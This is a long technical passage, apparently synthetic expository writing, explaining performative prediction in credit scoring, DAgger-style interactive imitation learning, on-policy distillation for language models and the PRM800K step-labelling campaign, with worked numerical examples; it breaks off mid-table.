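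The theorem also assumes that the bank sees the whole distribution after every deployment. The original finite-sample guarantee needs on the order of $(1/\varepsilon\delta)^m$ samples per round, where $m$ is the number of features plus the outcome and $\delta$ is the desired precision. With ten features and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 0.1, that is $10^{22}$ samples. Later analyses of gradient descent reduced this to realistic numbers under similar conditions.

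### The credit-scoring simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested the theory on 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, 45% of whom had defaulted. A logistic regression predicted default from ten features, and applicants could change three of them: the share of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each applicant wanted a low predicted risk but paid a cost of $\|x'-x\|^2/2\varepsilon$ for changing their features from $x$ to $x'$. The best response is to shift the three changeable features by

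$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$$

The shift had no effect on whether the person later defaulted.

Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\varepsilon$ was small and diverged when it was large. The theorem covers only the runs with $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Its condition requires $\varepsilon$ below 0.027, because the penalty term that made the loss strongly convex gave $\gamma = 1000/18{,}357$, or about 0.054, and $\beta$ was at least 2. At $\varepsilon = 0.027$, an applicant facing a coefficient of 0.5 would change the feature by about a hundredth of a standard deviation.

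The researchers also tried repeated gradient descent, which takes one step per round instead of refitting the model completely. It converged for small $\varepsilon$ too, although none of the runs met the stricter condition in the theorem for this method. The theorems allow for the worst possible reaction, and these applicants' reactions were easier to handle than that.

They may also have been easier than real ones. Under the formula above, every applicant shifts by the same amount, which lowers all the scores equally and leaves their ranking unchanged. Real people differ in how easily they can close a credit line. The simulation also left out the effect of interest rates on default.

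### What a stable model is worth

At the stable loan size of 1.33, $z$ averages 1.33. If the lender uses these data to evaluate loans of size 2, it will expect its loss to rise from −0.89 to −0.67. But making those loans would raise $z$ to 1.5 and lower the loss to −1. More data from the stable model would only make the lender more confident in its wrong prediction. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers.

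The optimum has the opposite problem. At $\theta = 2$, loans of 1.5 have the lowest predicted loss on the current data, −1.125. A lender that retrains will switch to 1.5, but its loss will be −0.94 once applicants react, and further retraining will take it back to 1.33.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) notes that a bank can check stability with data from one model, but to check optimality it must compare all models, each on the data it would produce. In the bandit terms used earlier, a stable model has no standard regret but may have high policy regret.

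When applicants react only weakly, the difference between a stable model and an optimum hardly matters. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ is the most that the loss can change when the data move by one unit. If the mean of $z$ were $1 + 0.01\theta$, the lender would lose only 0.00005 by using the stable model instead of the optimum.

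With a stronger reaction, the stable model can be the worst one available. Suppose loan sizes run from 0 to 1 and the mean of $z$ is $0.75\theta$, so that small loans are nearly useless to borrowers. A lender that starts at 1 retrains to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and ends up lending nothing. It then makes no profit, while every other loan size would have made one, up to 0.25 at the largest size. All the conditions of the convergence theorem hold, and so does the bound on the distance between the stable model and the optimum, but that bound is 1.5, which is more than the whole range of loan sizes.

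How much the lender gives up also depends on its loss function. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate two ways of lowering the loss. Learning fits the current data better, and steering moves the data somewhere more favourable. When the lender moves from 1.33 to 2, the poorer fit to the current data adds 0.22 to its loss and steering removes 0.33. If the lender wanted only to predict $z$ and used the squared error $(\theta-z)^2/2$, it would still choose the same model on any fixed data, because the two losses differ by $z^2/2$, which does not involve $\theta$. But steering would bring no benefit as long as the spread of $z$ stayed the same, so 1.33 would be the optimum.

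Steering can also hurt the people being scored. The following loan example, with invented numbers, adapts a biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues. Half the applicants belong to a risky group. The model predicts that a share $0.5+\theta$ of this group will default. The actual share is $0.7 + 0.25\theta$, because worse scores bring worse terms. The safe group is the mirror image. The stable model predicts that 77% of the risky group will default, and 77% do. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 90%, and 80% default. Its predictions are further from the actual default rates, but it pushes the groups apart, which makes each person's outcome easier to predict and reduces the average squared error from 0.179 to 0.170. A bank that cares about its customers should prefer the stable model or choose a loss that includes defaults as well as errors.

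### Ruling out models without deploying them

A bank that wants the optimum has to find out how applicants would react to models it has not used. This looks like a bandit problem in which every possible model is an arm. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, show that the bank's position is better than an ordinary gambler's. Pulling an arm normally reveals one noisy reward, but deploying a model reveals a sample from its whole data distribution. The bank can then calculate how any other model would have done on the same data:

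$$\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = E_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

This differs from the true performative risk of $\theta'$ only because applicants would react differently to $\theta'$, and the sensitivity limits that difference. After the bank deploys $\theta$, it therefore knows that

$$\big|\mathrm{PR}(\theta') - \mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta')\big| \le L_z\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

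An ordinary Lipschitz bandit method, which assumes only that similar arms have similar rewards, starts from the deployed model's own risk and allows for a larger error:

$$\big|\mathrm{PR}(\theta') - \mathrm{PR}(\theta)\big| \le (L_\theta + L_z\varepsilon)\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

The extra term $L_\theta$ bounds how fast the loss changes with the model when the data is fixed. The bank can calculate that change exactly, so it doesn't need to treat it as unknown.

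Suppose the lender's loans lie between 0 and 2 and all borrowers bring in the same $z$. Then $L_z\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and $L_\theta$ is 1.5. The lender deploys $\theta = 1$, sees $z = 1.25$ and has a loss of −0.75. It can now bound the loss of models it has never tried:

| Model | True loss | Range from the ordinary method | Range from performative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.75 to 1.25 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
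| 1.5 | −0.94 | −1.75 to 0.25 | −1 to −0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | −2.75 to 1.25 | −1 to 0 |

Even in the best case, a loan size of 0 has a loss of −0.5, which is worse than the −0.75 the lender already has. The same calculation rules out every model below 0.5. The ordinary method can't rule out anything after one deployment, because its most optimistic estimate for an untried model is never worse than the result already observed.

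If the lender next deploys $\theta = 2$ and gets −1, only the models from 1.5 to 2 remain, so the lender has eliminated the stable model, 1.33, without deploying it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues' algorithm repeats this in phases, with an error tolerance of 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 and so on. In each phase it

- spreads a net of candidate models over the region still in play, with a spacing equal to the tolerance divided by $L_z\varepsilon$;
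- deploys a randomly chosen candidate for long enough to estimate its data within the tolerance, which takes about four times as many samples whenever the tolerance halves;
- updates the lower bound for every model and discards those whose lower bound exceeds the best upper bound by more than twice the tolerance;
- drops candidates that have no surviving models nearby, and moves on to the next one.

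The algorithm sometimes deploys a candidate that it already knows to be poor, because the data will help it to judge the candidate's neighbours.

Regret here is the total excess of the deployed models' performative risk over the optimum's. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound after $T$ deployments is

$$\sqrt{T} + T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}(L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}} \quad\text{against}\quad T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}(L_\theta+L_z\varepsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}}$$

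for the ordinary method. The exponent $d$, the zooming dimension, measures how many near-optimal models the method has to tell apart. It is at most the number of parameters, and it is never larger for the new algorithm than for the ordinary one. With 10,000 deployments, $L_z\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $L_\theta = 1$, the bounds are about 420 and 1,050 when $d$ is 2, and about 780 and 5,000 when $d$ is 10. If applicants do not react at all, the new bound falls to $\sqrt{T}$, or 100, while the ordinary method still searches as if it knew nothing about the loss.

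The comparison leaves out a factor for the complexity of the set of models, and this factor can cancel the advantage when the set is very complex. The bank also has to know $L_z$ and $\varepsilon$ in advance, and it could discard the optimum if it uses too low a value for either. Finally, the calculation needs an outcome for every applicant, but the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid their loans.

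Knowing the form of the reaction makes the search much easier. If the data shift in proportion to the parameters, as in the credit-scoring simulation, a variant of the algorithm estimates the shift directly, and its regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$. In the lender's noise-free example, loan sizes of 1 and 2 give $z = 1.25$ and $z = 1.5$. If the lender knows the relation is a straight line, it can calculate the optimum from these two deployments.

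### Mixtures of models

Real reactions often change abruptly when a prediction crosses a cutoff. Schools in Wisconsin give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff, and the graduation rate changes abruptly at that point. In an extreme version, which follows an example by Perdomo and colleagues, all students get the same prediction. If it is below one half, the school helps them and they all graduate. Otherwise, none of them graduate. Retraining therefore moves a prediction of 0 to 1 and a prediction of 1 back to 0, so no stable model exists.

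Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by letting the school choose at random from several models. They call a mixture $\mu$ stable if no single model would have had a lower loss on the data that the mixture produces:

$$E_{\theta\sim\mu}E_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta) \le \min_{\theta'} E_{\theta\sim\mu}E_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta')$$

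Any online learning algorithm with low standard regret produces such a mixture. If the algorithm deploys $T$ models in turn, an equal mixture of them is stable up to a gap of $\mathrm{Regret}_T/T$. This is because the loss on each round's sample equals the expected loss on that round's distribution, apart from noise that averages out to zero. The gap is therefore at most the average difference between the algorithm's loss and that of the best fixed model on the same samples, which is the regret divided by $T$. The argument doesn't rely on how the data depend on the model, so it needs no condition on sensitivity, or even continuity.

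If the school retrains on all past students instead of only the latest group, its predictions run 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on, approaching one half. About half the students graduate, and no other fixed prediction would have fitted the record better. The mixture is also close to optimal here, with a squared error near 0.25. A constant prediction of 49% would have a slightly higher error, 0.26, but every student would get help and graduate. Neither stability nor optimality reflects this benefit to students, because the loss measures only accuracy.

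The method's drawback is the number of deployments it needs. For a convex loss and gradient descent, the gap after $T$ deployments is at most $1.5\,GD/\sqrt{T}$, where $G$ bounds the size of the gradient and $D$ is the width of the parameter range. If $GD = 1$, this bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 only after 22,500 deployments, which is more than 400 years of weekly retraining.

*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), a second paper by the same researchers, cuts the number to about $d\log(1/\text{gap})$ for $d$ parameters. With ten parameters and a gap of 0.01, that is about 46, before constants and smaller factors. The paper also proves that no method can do much better for small gaps. The algorithm deploys a model, measures the average gradient of the loss on the resulting data, and discards the part of the parameter space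 that lies in the direction of that gradient. When little space is left, it computes weights for the deployed models offline.

With one parameter, this is close to repeated halving. The lender starts with the range from 0 to 2 and deploys 1. On the resulting data, larger loans would reduce its loss, so it discards everything below 1. It then deploys 1.5, finds that smaller loans look better, and discards everything above 1.5, including the optimum. Deploying 1.25 narrows the range to between 1.25 and 1.5, which contains the stable model. The confidence bounds kept the models from 1.5 to 2 because they accounted for borrowers' reactions, which the gradient on fixed data leaves out.

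The faster method needs fewer deployments but not necessarily fewer labels. For general convex losses, it needs on the order of $d/\text{gap}^2$ samples in total, or 100,000 in the example, whereas the slower method can take a single sample per deployment. The faster method suits a platform that has plentiful data but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. A team with 300 labels a week would run out of labels before it ran out of deployments.

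When the original condition $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma \le 1$ holds, the bank does not have to randomise, because the average of the models in the faster method's mixture is itself stable. When the ratio is well above 1, finding a single stable model belongs to a class of problems with no known efficient method. Both papers rely on convex losses. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex loss for which every mixture has a gap of at least 1/4, so the results do not carry over directly to neural networks, including the reward models discussed later.

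### Reacting applicants in a changing economy

A bank's applicants also change when interest rates rise or a large employer closes. Lee and Zrnic, whose mixture of responsive and outside data appeared at the start, study what retraining can achieve when both happen at once. The stable model now moves over time, so they measure dynamic regret against the whole sequence of stable models $\theta_t^{PS}$. For repeated retraining it is at most

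$$\frac{L}{1-\kappa}\Big(\|\theta_1-\theta_1^{PS}\| + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|\theta_t^{PS}-\theta_{t+1}^{PS}\|\Big), \qquad \kappa = (1-\alpha_{\min})\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

$L$ bounds how fast the performative risk changes with the model, and $\alpha_{\min}$ is the smallest share of outside data in any round. The sum is the path length, which has the same role as the variation budget for drifting bandits but measures how much the stable model moves rather than how much the rewards do.

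Suppose half of the lender's borrowers respond to the loan size as before, while the other half have a mean $z$ of 1 whatever the lender does. The stable loan size is then 1.14. If an economic boom raises the unresponsive half's mean to 2, the stable size rises to 1.71, and retraining gives 1.64 and then 1.71. One such change adds little regret, but if boom and slump alternated every round, each model would suit the previous round's conditions and the regret would keep growing.

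Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit records of 30,000 people. When they redrew the outside data at random every round, regret was lower if its share of the total data shrank quickly. When they kept the outside data fixed, regret was lower if its share stayed large, and lowest when all the data came from outside.

An algorithm can have low regret against stable models even if those models perform poorly. Lee and Zrnic analyse an algorithm that pursues the optimum instead. It deploys two slightly different models at once, each to half the population, and moves towards the one with the lower loss. If every round's performative risk is convex, the algorithm's regret against the moving optimum is of order $d\sqrt{T}(1 + P)$, where $P$ is the path length of the optimum.

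The same comparison can test a model that looks stable. Suppose the lender at 1.33 offers loans of 1.43 to a random half of its customers and 1.23 to the rest. By the formula for performative risk, the losses are −0.92 and −0.85, so larger loans are better, contrary to the lender's existing data. If individual losses have a standard deviation of 1, each group needs about 1,800 borrowers for the difference to be twice its standard error. That is a lot of borrowers to test one direction in a one-parameter model, but labels from the stable model alone would not show that larger loans are better, however many the lender collected. The test also requires that borrowers react to the loan they are offered and not to the other group's.

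Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to policies that act over many steps, such as a self-driving car whose driving style changes how pedestrians behave. Earlier work in this area retrained the policy until it was stable, which can leave it a fixed distance from the optimum. Their algorithm makes small changes to the policy and measures the effect on total reward, including the effect of the surroundings' reaction. They prove that it gets close to the optimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the desired accuracy. The proof requires that the policy visit every situation often enough and that a bonus for randomness in the policy outweigh the strength of the reaction. A strong reaction therefore requires a large bonus, and the policy that is optimal with the bonus may be far from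 the one that earns the most reward.

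## Expert corrections on the learner's own path: the DAgger algorithm

In imitation learning, a policy learns a task from examples of what an expert does. The simplest method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. For driving, the model learns to predict an expert driver's steering from camera images. When the model drives, a small error takes the car towards the edge of the road, where the expert never went. The model has no example of how to get back, so it is likely to make another error, which takes the car further from anything in the training data.

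The items to label here are the states (situations) the policy reaches, so the policy's own actions determine their distribution. Unlike a loan applicant, the expert doesn't react to the model. The right steering for a given image stays the same, so old labels remain correct however much the policy changes. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the standard remedy, therefore keeps every label it collects and adds new ones for the states the latest policy reaches.

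### Why errors compound

Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each costing at most 1, and a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step when tested on the expert's states. Until its first mistake, it follows the expert's path. The chance that the first mistake comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon$, and in the worst case every later step is wrong too. The expected extra cost is then at most

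$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \frac{\varepsilon T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2$$

If the policy had a 0.1% chance of error at each step and got every step wrong after its first mistake, it would average about 4.9 mistakes in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes. If one mistake did not lead to others, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) introduced DAgger in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, where they point out that some problems do produce this quadratic growth.

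The growth is only linear if the policy has a low error rate in the states it reaches itself and the expert could recover from its mistakes. To see why, imagine that the policy acts for the first few steps and the expert takes over for the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes a single action, in a state that the policy reached. If the policy agrees with the expert there, the cost stays the same. If it disagrees, the expert takes over straight afterwards, and the extra cost is at most some number $u$. Moving the handover from the start of the task to the end takes $T$ such changes, so

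$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the expected total cost, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\varepsilon$ is now the policy's average error rate on its own states.

The value of $u$ depends on how well the expert can recover from a mistake. If the expert can always steer back at a cost of 3, the bound on the extra cost of a 200-step drive with a 0.1% error rate is 0.6. If one wrong turn sends the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as 200, which raises the bound to 40. This equals $\varepsilon T^2$, so labels on the policy's own states bring no guaranteed benefit. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, use the term recoverability for the expert's ability to correct a mistake at limited cost, and note that interactive labelling can need far fewer labels than cloning when $u$ is much smaller than $T$.

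The error rates in the two bounds can differ widely. A cloned policy may be wrong in 0.1% of the expert's states and in 10% of the states it reaches on its own.

### The algorithm step by step

DAgger aims to lower the error rate on the policy's own states:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The expert and the current policy then share control. At each step in round $i$, the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and the policy chooses it otherwise.
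3. The expert labels every state reached with the action they would have taken, including the states where the policy acted.
4. The new labels join all the earlier ones.
5. A new policy trains on the whole collection, and the process returns to step 2.

The expert's share of control has to shrink toward zero over the rounds. If it starts at 100% and halves each round, it is 12.5% in the fourth. The simplest version drops it to zero after the first round. After the last round, the team keeps the policy that does best in validation.

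Sharing control saves labels in the early rounds, when a poor policy would spend much of its time in states that later policies never reach. Keeping the old labels prevents instability, because a policy trained only on the latest states could lose its skill in earlier ones and then return to them, much as the lender in the credit example swung between two loan sizes. Ross and colleagues observed this instability in a platform game when they set an older method, SEARN, to replace the whole policy each round. Some developers of reward models pool preference labels across rounds for similar reasons.

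Pooling assumes that the expert's standards stay the same. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) simulates a robot whose expert switches to a different goal in the fifth episode, so the earlier labels then steer the robot toward the wrong goal.

### A changing distribution as a sequence of losses

The proof treats each round as one move in an online learning problem. The policy $\pi_i$ determines which states appear in round $i$, and those states give every possible policy $\pi$ a loss:

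$$\ell_i(\pi) = E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

Here $d_{\pi_i}$ is the distribution of states that $\pi_i$ reaches, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ measures how much $\pi$ disagrees with the expert in state $s$. Online learning theory allows the losses to change in any way, even adversarially, so it covers losses that depend on the learner's last policy. Training on the pooled data means choosing the policy with the lowest total loss so far, a rule called Follow the Leader. If the losses are strongly convex, the rule's average regret $\gamma_N$ after $N$ rounds shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$.

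Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the lowest average loss that any single policy could have had over all $N$ rounds. By the definition of regret, the policies' average loss on their own states is at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$, and at least one policy does no worse than the average:

$$\min_{i}\; E_{s\sim d_{\pi_i}}\big[\ell(s,\pi_i)\big] \le \varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$$

(Any control the expert still has adds another term, which shrinks as that control is reduced.) Combining this with the earlier bound, Ross and colleagues prove that after about $uT$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors, some policy has a total cost that exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant.

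Farina and Perdomo's argument about mixtures of models has the same structure, but in their setting low regret guaranteed only stability, and a stable lender could earn much less than the best one. In imitation learning, the loss counts disagreements with an expert whose answers are available in every state. If some policy in the set can match the expert everywhere, $\varepsilon_N$ is zero, and low regret leads to a policy that is also close to optimal on its own data.

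If no policy in the set can match the expert in all the states visited, $\varepsilon_N$ stays above zero, and early rounds with poor policies can raise it. The guarantee applies to some policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last, and doesn't imply that this policy will outperform the expert. With a few sampled runs per round, the basic version of the theorem requires a number of rounds proportional to $T^2$, or 10,000 for a 100-step task before constants, though the experiments needed 20 or fewer.

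Convexity is a further restriction. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, prove that if the loss counts wrong actions, picking one policy per round from a fixed set cannot guarantee that average regret vanishes. Random mixtures of policies can, under extra assumptions. To bring average regret down to 0.01, one of their algorithms uses on the order of 10,000 labels in 10,000 rounds, which would take a company that retrains weekly about 192 years. Another uses a similar number of labels in about 100 rounds, which would take the same company about two years.

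### Karts, platforms and handwriting

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a racing game, Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space. A human expert provided the steering labels, and a simple linear model learned to predict them from small images. Each round used one lap of data, about 1,000 labels. Cloning did not improve with more data, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. An earlier interactive method, SMILe, still fell off the track about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

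In the platform game Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. A Mario trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and never showed how to get free. With 5,000 labels per round, DAgger's Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units through stages about 4,250 long when the expert's share of control halved each round, and 2,980 when the expert stopped acting after the first round. The researchers suggest that the second version did slightly worse because its early data contained many examples of Mario standing in the same spot.

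The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the model read words one letter at a time and used each guess to help predict the next letter. Accuracy was 83.6% when training always supplied the correct previous letter and 85.5% with DAgger. In this task, a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input, so errors compound less.

### Rationing the expert's time

DAgger requires a label for every state, so half an hour of driving at 30 images a second would require 54,000 labels. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, add that people label poorly when the car doesn't respond to their steering and soon tire.

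Their method, SafeDAgger, trains a classifier to predict whether the policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. If so, the expert takes over, and only those states receive labels. In a racing simulator with a rule-based program as the expert, SafeDAgger and DAgger each trained on 70,000 new labels over three rounds, but DAgger's labels were for a random sample of the states it visited. SafeDAgger improved much faster and drove the test tracks perfectly after the third round, so the advantage came from the choice of states.

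The classifier reads the policy's internal features, and Zhang and Cho refit it after every policy update. An old classifier would keep triggering expert queries in states the policy has since mastered and could miss mistakes in states it has only begun to reach. Even with refitting, a state that the classifier wrongly marks as safe receives no label, so adding a few randomly chosen queries would be sensible.

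*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the supervisor set a target rate of help requests, such as 1% of steps. The robot requests help when a state is novel or risky. A state is novel if the actions chosen by an ensemble of five policies differ widely, and risky if a learned estimate of the chance of finishing the task is low. For a 1% target, the program resets the thresholds for novelty and risk after each episode so that 1% of the states visited so far would exceed each one. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, novelty triggered requests in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%.

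| Method | Interventions in training | Human actions in training | Success alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger (longer interventions) | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger (the human decides when) | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

The human actions exclude the 2,687 that all four methods started with. ThriftyDAgger interrupted people rarely but kept them much longer, so it reduces their burden only if interruptions are more burdensome than labels. The extra labels can't explain its whole advantage, though. A version without the novelty test used 2,555 human actions, more than HG-DAgger, and succeeded only 49% of the time. When ten people each supervised three simulated robots, ThriftyDAgger needed the fewest human actions and completed 9.2 tasks per session, compared with 5.1 for the next best methods.

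If the rate of requests is held constant, the expert gets just as many after the policy improves. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives a driving example in which a fixed uncertainty threshold failed to trigger a request when the car in front swerved suddenly, and later triggered one on a curve that the policy could handle. The paper also describes ThriftyDAgger's thresholds as set in advance, although ThriftyDAgger fixes only its target rate in advance.

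Their alternative compares the current policy's actions with stored expert actions and trains a network to predict where the two differ. The stored labels remain correct, so this comparison can update the rule for requesting help without new labels. With about 2,000 expert steps per method, the resulting policies completed 82% of test drives, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. The experts were trained networks, so the experiments did not account for human fatigue. The scores come from the best checkpoint of each run.

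*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) avoids refitting the takeover rule by making it independent of the policy. A general-purpose model estimates the robot's progress from camera images, and a person takes over if progress falls sharply within 75 steps or shows no upward trend over 225. The settings were the same for every policy and task. Over two rounds on real robots, the success rate rose from 65% to 80% on block stacking and also rose on the other three tasks. The method did better than both comparison methods on two tasks, tied with one of them on a third and did worse than ThriftyDAgger on the fourth. Each success rate comes from only 20 trials, so one extra success adds 5 percentage points.

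Li and colleagues left three other methods out of the robot tests because refitting them to each new policy with so few trials gave unstable results. Their own rule reacts only after something has gone wrong, so it can't be used for tasks where a mistake can't be undone. An error in the progress estimate can only cause an unnecessary request for help or a missed failure. It can't teach the robot a wrong action, because the policy trains on human corrections, not the estimate.

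### On-policy distillation in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, usually a stronger model. If the student trains only on the teacher's texts, it gets no training in continuing from its own mistakes. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) identifies this as a cause of compounding error in long answers.

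On-policy distillation applies DAgger's remedy. The student writes a text, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token, given what the student has written so far. As *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out, training minimizes

$$E_{x,\;\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\Big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $\hat y$ is the student's text, and $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for token $t$. Most implementations save computation by using only the token that the student actually wrote, with the loss $\log p_t - \log q_t$. Suppose the student gives two tokens 50% each and the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The loss is −0.59 if the student writes the teacher's favourite and 1.61 if it writes the other. The average is 0.51, which is exactly the KL divergence.

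*Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system in which either a teacher on a separate server scores each finished text, or a second model loaded beside the student scores it during the training step. A label therefore takes some computation but no human time, so there is less need to ration requests. The usual form of the method also drops DAgger's pooling and trains on the current student's texts. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) applies the method at an earlier stage of training, where the student continues passages from ordinary documents and the teacher scores the continuations.

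The teacher doesn't have to be better than the student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares a possibly weaker teacher before and after reinforcement learning and trains the student on the difference, rather than training it to match the teacher's level.

Recent theoretical papers differ on how much students gain from practising on their own texts. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that the guarantee for cloning need not worsen as the task gets longer. The proof requires a limited range of total reward, a limited set of policies and training with log loss, the usual loss for language models. But *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves that with a noisy expert, learning from fixed demonstrations depends exponentially on task length, while online imitation depends on it polynomially at worst.

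Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) suggest why the answers differ. On tasks of 50 to 450 steps, cloning's error rose strongly with task length, and DAgger's rose less. The results suggest that this happened more because the students could not represent the expert's policy than because they lacked data. A small language model that imitates a much larger one may well have the same limitation.

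Even a student that benefits from training on its own texts may not need fresh ones at every step. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) finds that training on a fixed set of texts the student wrote beforehand often works better than sampling new ones throughout. It recommends measuring how much the student and teacher overlap at the start to choose between the two.

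## Choosing which solution steps people check: the PRM800K labelling campaign

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model can label every token quickly. Checking a mathematical solution by hand is much slower, because a person has to decide whether each line follows from the ones before. In 2023, OpenAI had people check about 75,000 solutions this way and used a reward model to pick most of them. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes the campaign, which produced the public dataset PRM800K. The models are long out of date, but the campaign is still a well-documented case of a model selecting which solutions people label for its own training.

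The same version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions throughout, so any change in what reached the labellers came from the selection.

### Ten rounds of convincing wrong answers

An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is correct, while a process reward model (PRM) predicts whether each step is correct. The PRM800K labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral (for ambiguous cases), and in the main phase they stopped at the first negative step. The PRM's score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the step probabilities. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.17.

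In the first phase, which supplied about 5% of the labels, people judged several alternatives for each next step. This was slow and repetitive. The second phase had ten rounds, each with the same procedure:

1. The policy wrote a number of solutions to each problem.
2. A program compared their final answers with the answer key.
3. The current best PRM scored the solutions, and the labellers received the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers.
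4. The researchers retrained the PRM on all the latest data before the next round.

If a solution has a high score and a wrong answer, the PRM must have misjudged at least one step, apart from occasional errors in the automatic grading. The rule can therefore find the PRM's confident mistakes, which an ensemble would miss if all its members made them too. But the rule needs an answer key, and the company in the earlier examples has none for its customers' questions.

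The selection changed the data considerably:

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with a correct final answer | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Correct steps | 58.6% | 74.1% |

This imbalance made PRM800K, whose labels were chosen to improve the process reward model, a poor training set for the outcome model. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained the outcome model on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem rather than on PRM800K alone.

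Convincing mistakes may also fool people. Before the second phase, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions. Each round included another 10 to 20 problems for quality control.

The final PRM picked a correct solution from a large sample for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. This figure doesn't show how much choosing which solutions to label helped, because there was no second campaign with random selection to compare it with. Running one would have cost too much.

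### The estimated gain of 2.6 times

To measure the effect of selection, Lightman and colleagues replaced the human labellers with their large PRM and trained much smaller reward models on its labels. They first trained a small selector on one solution per problem, then used it to score how convincing 1,000 solutions per problem were. Of the solutions they chose to label, 80% were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers, and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest, whether right or wrong.

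The researchers used the slopes of lines fitted to the results to estimate that this selection was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection, so 100 chosen solutions per problem would be worth about 260 random ones. The largest chosen set, with 200 solutions per problem, did slightly worse than the trend predicted. Their best explanation is that 200 is a large part of a pool of 1,000, so the chosen solutions were not varied enough for selection to help as much.

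The labels in this test came from a model that had learned from convincing wrong answers, so it may have judged such solutions more reliably than people would. The estimate of 2.6 also applies to a selector trained once, while the human campaign retrained its selector between rounds. When Lightman and colleagues repeatedly retrained the selector in this test on all the labels so far, the process became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They still expected some form of retraining to help, but said they had no concrete evidence that it would.

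### Out-of-date acquisition scores

An acquisition score can go out of date even when the policy doesn't change, because the labels change the reward model. Suppose a policy makes three kinds of mistake, and each round of labels teaches the reward model to catch whichever kind it currently scores highest:

| Mistake | Score at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a minus sign | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
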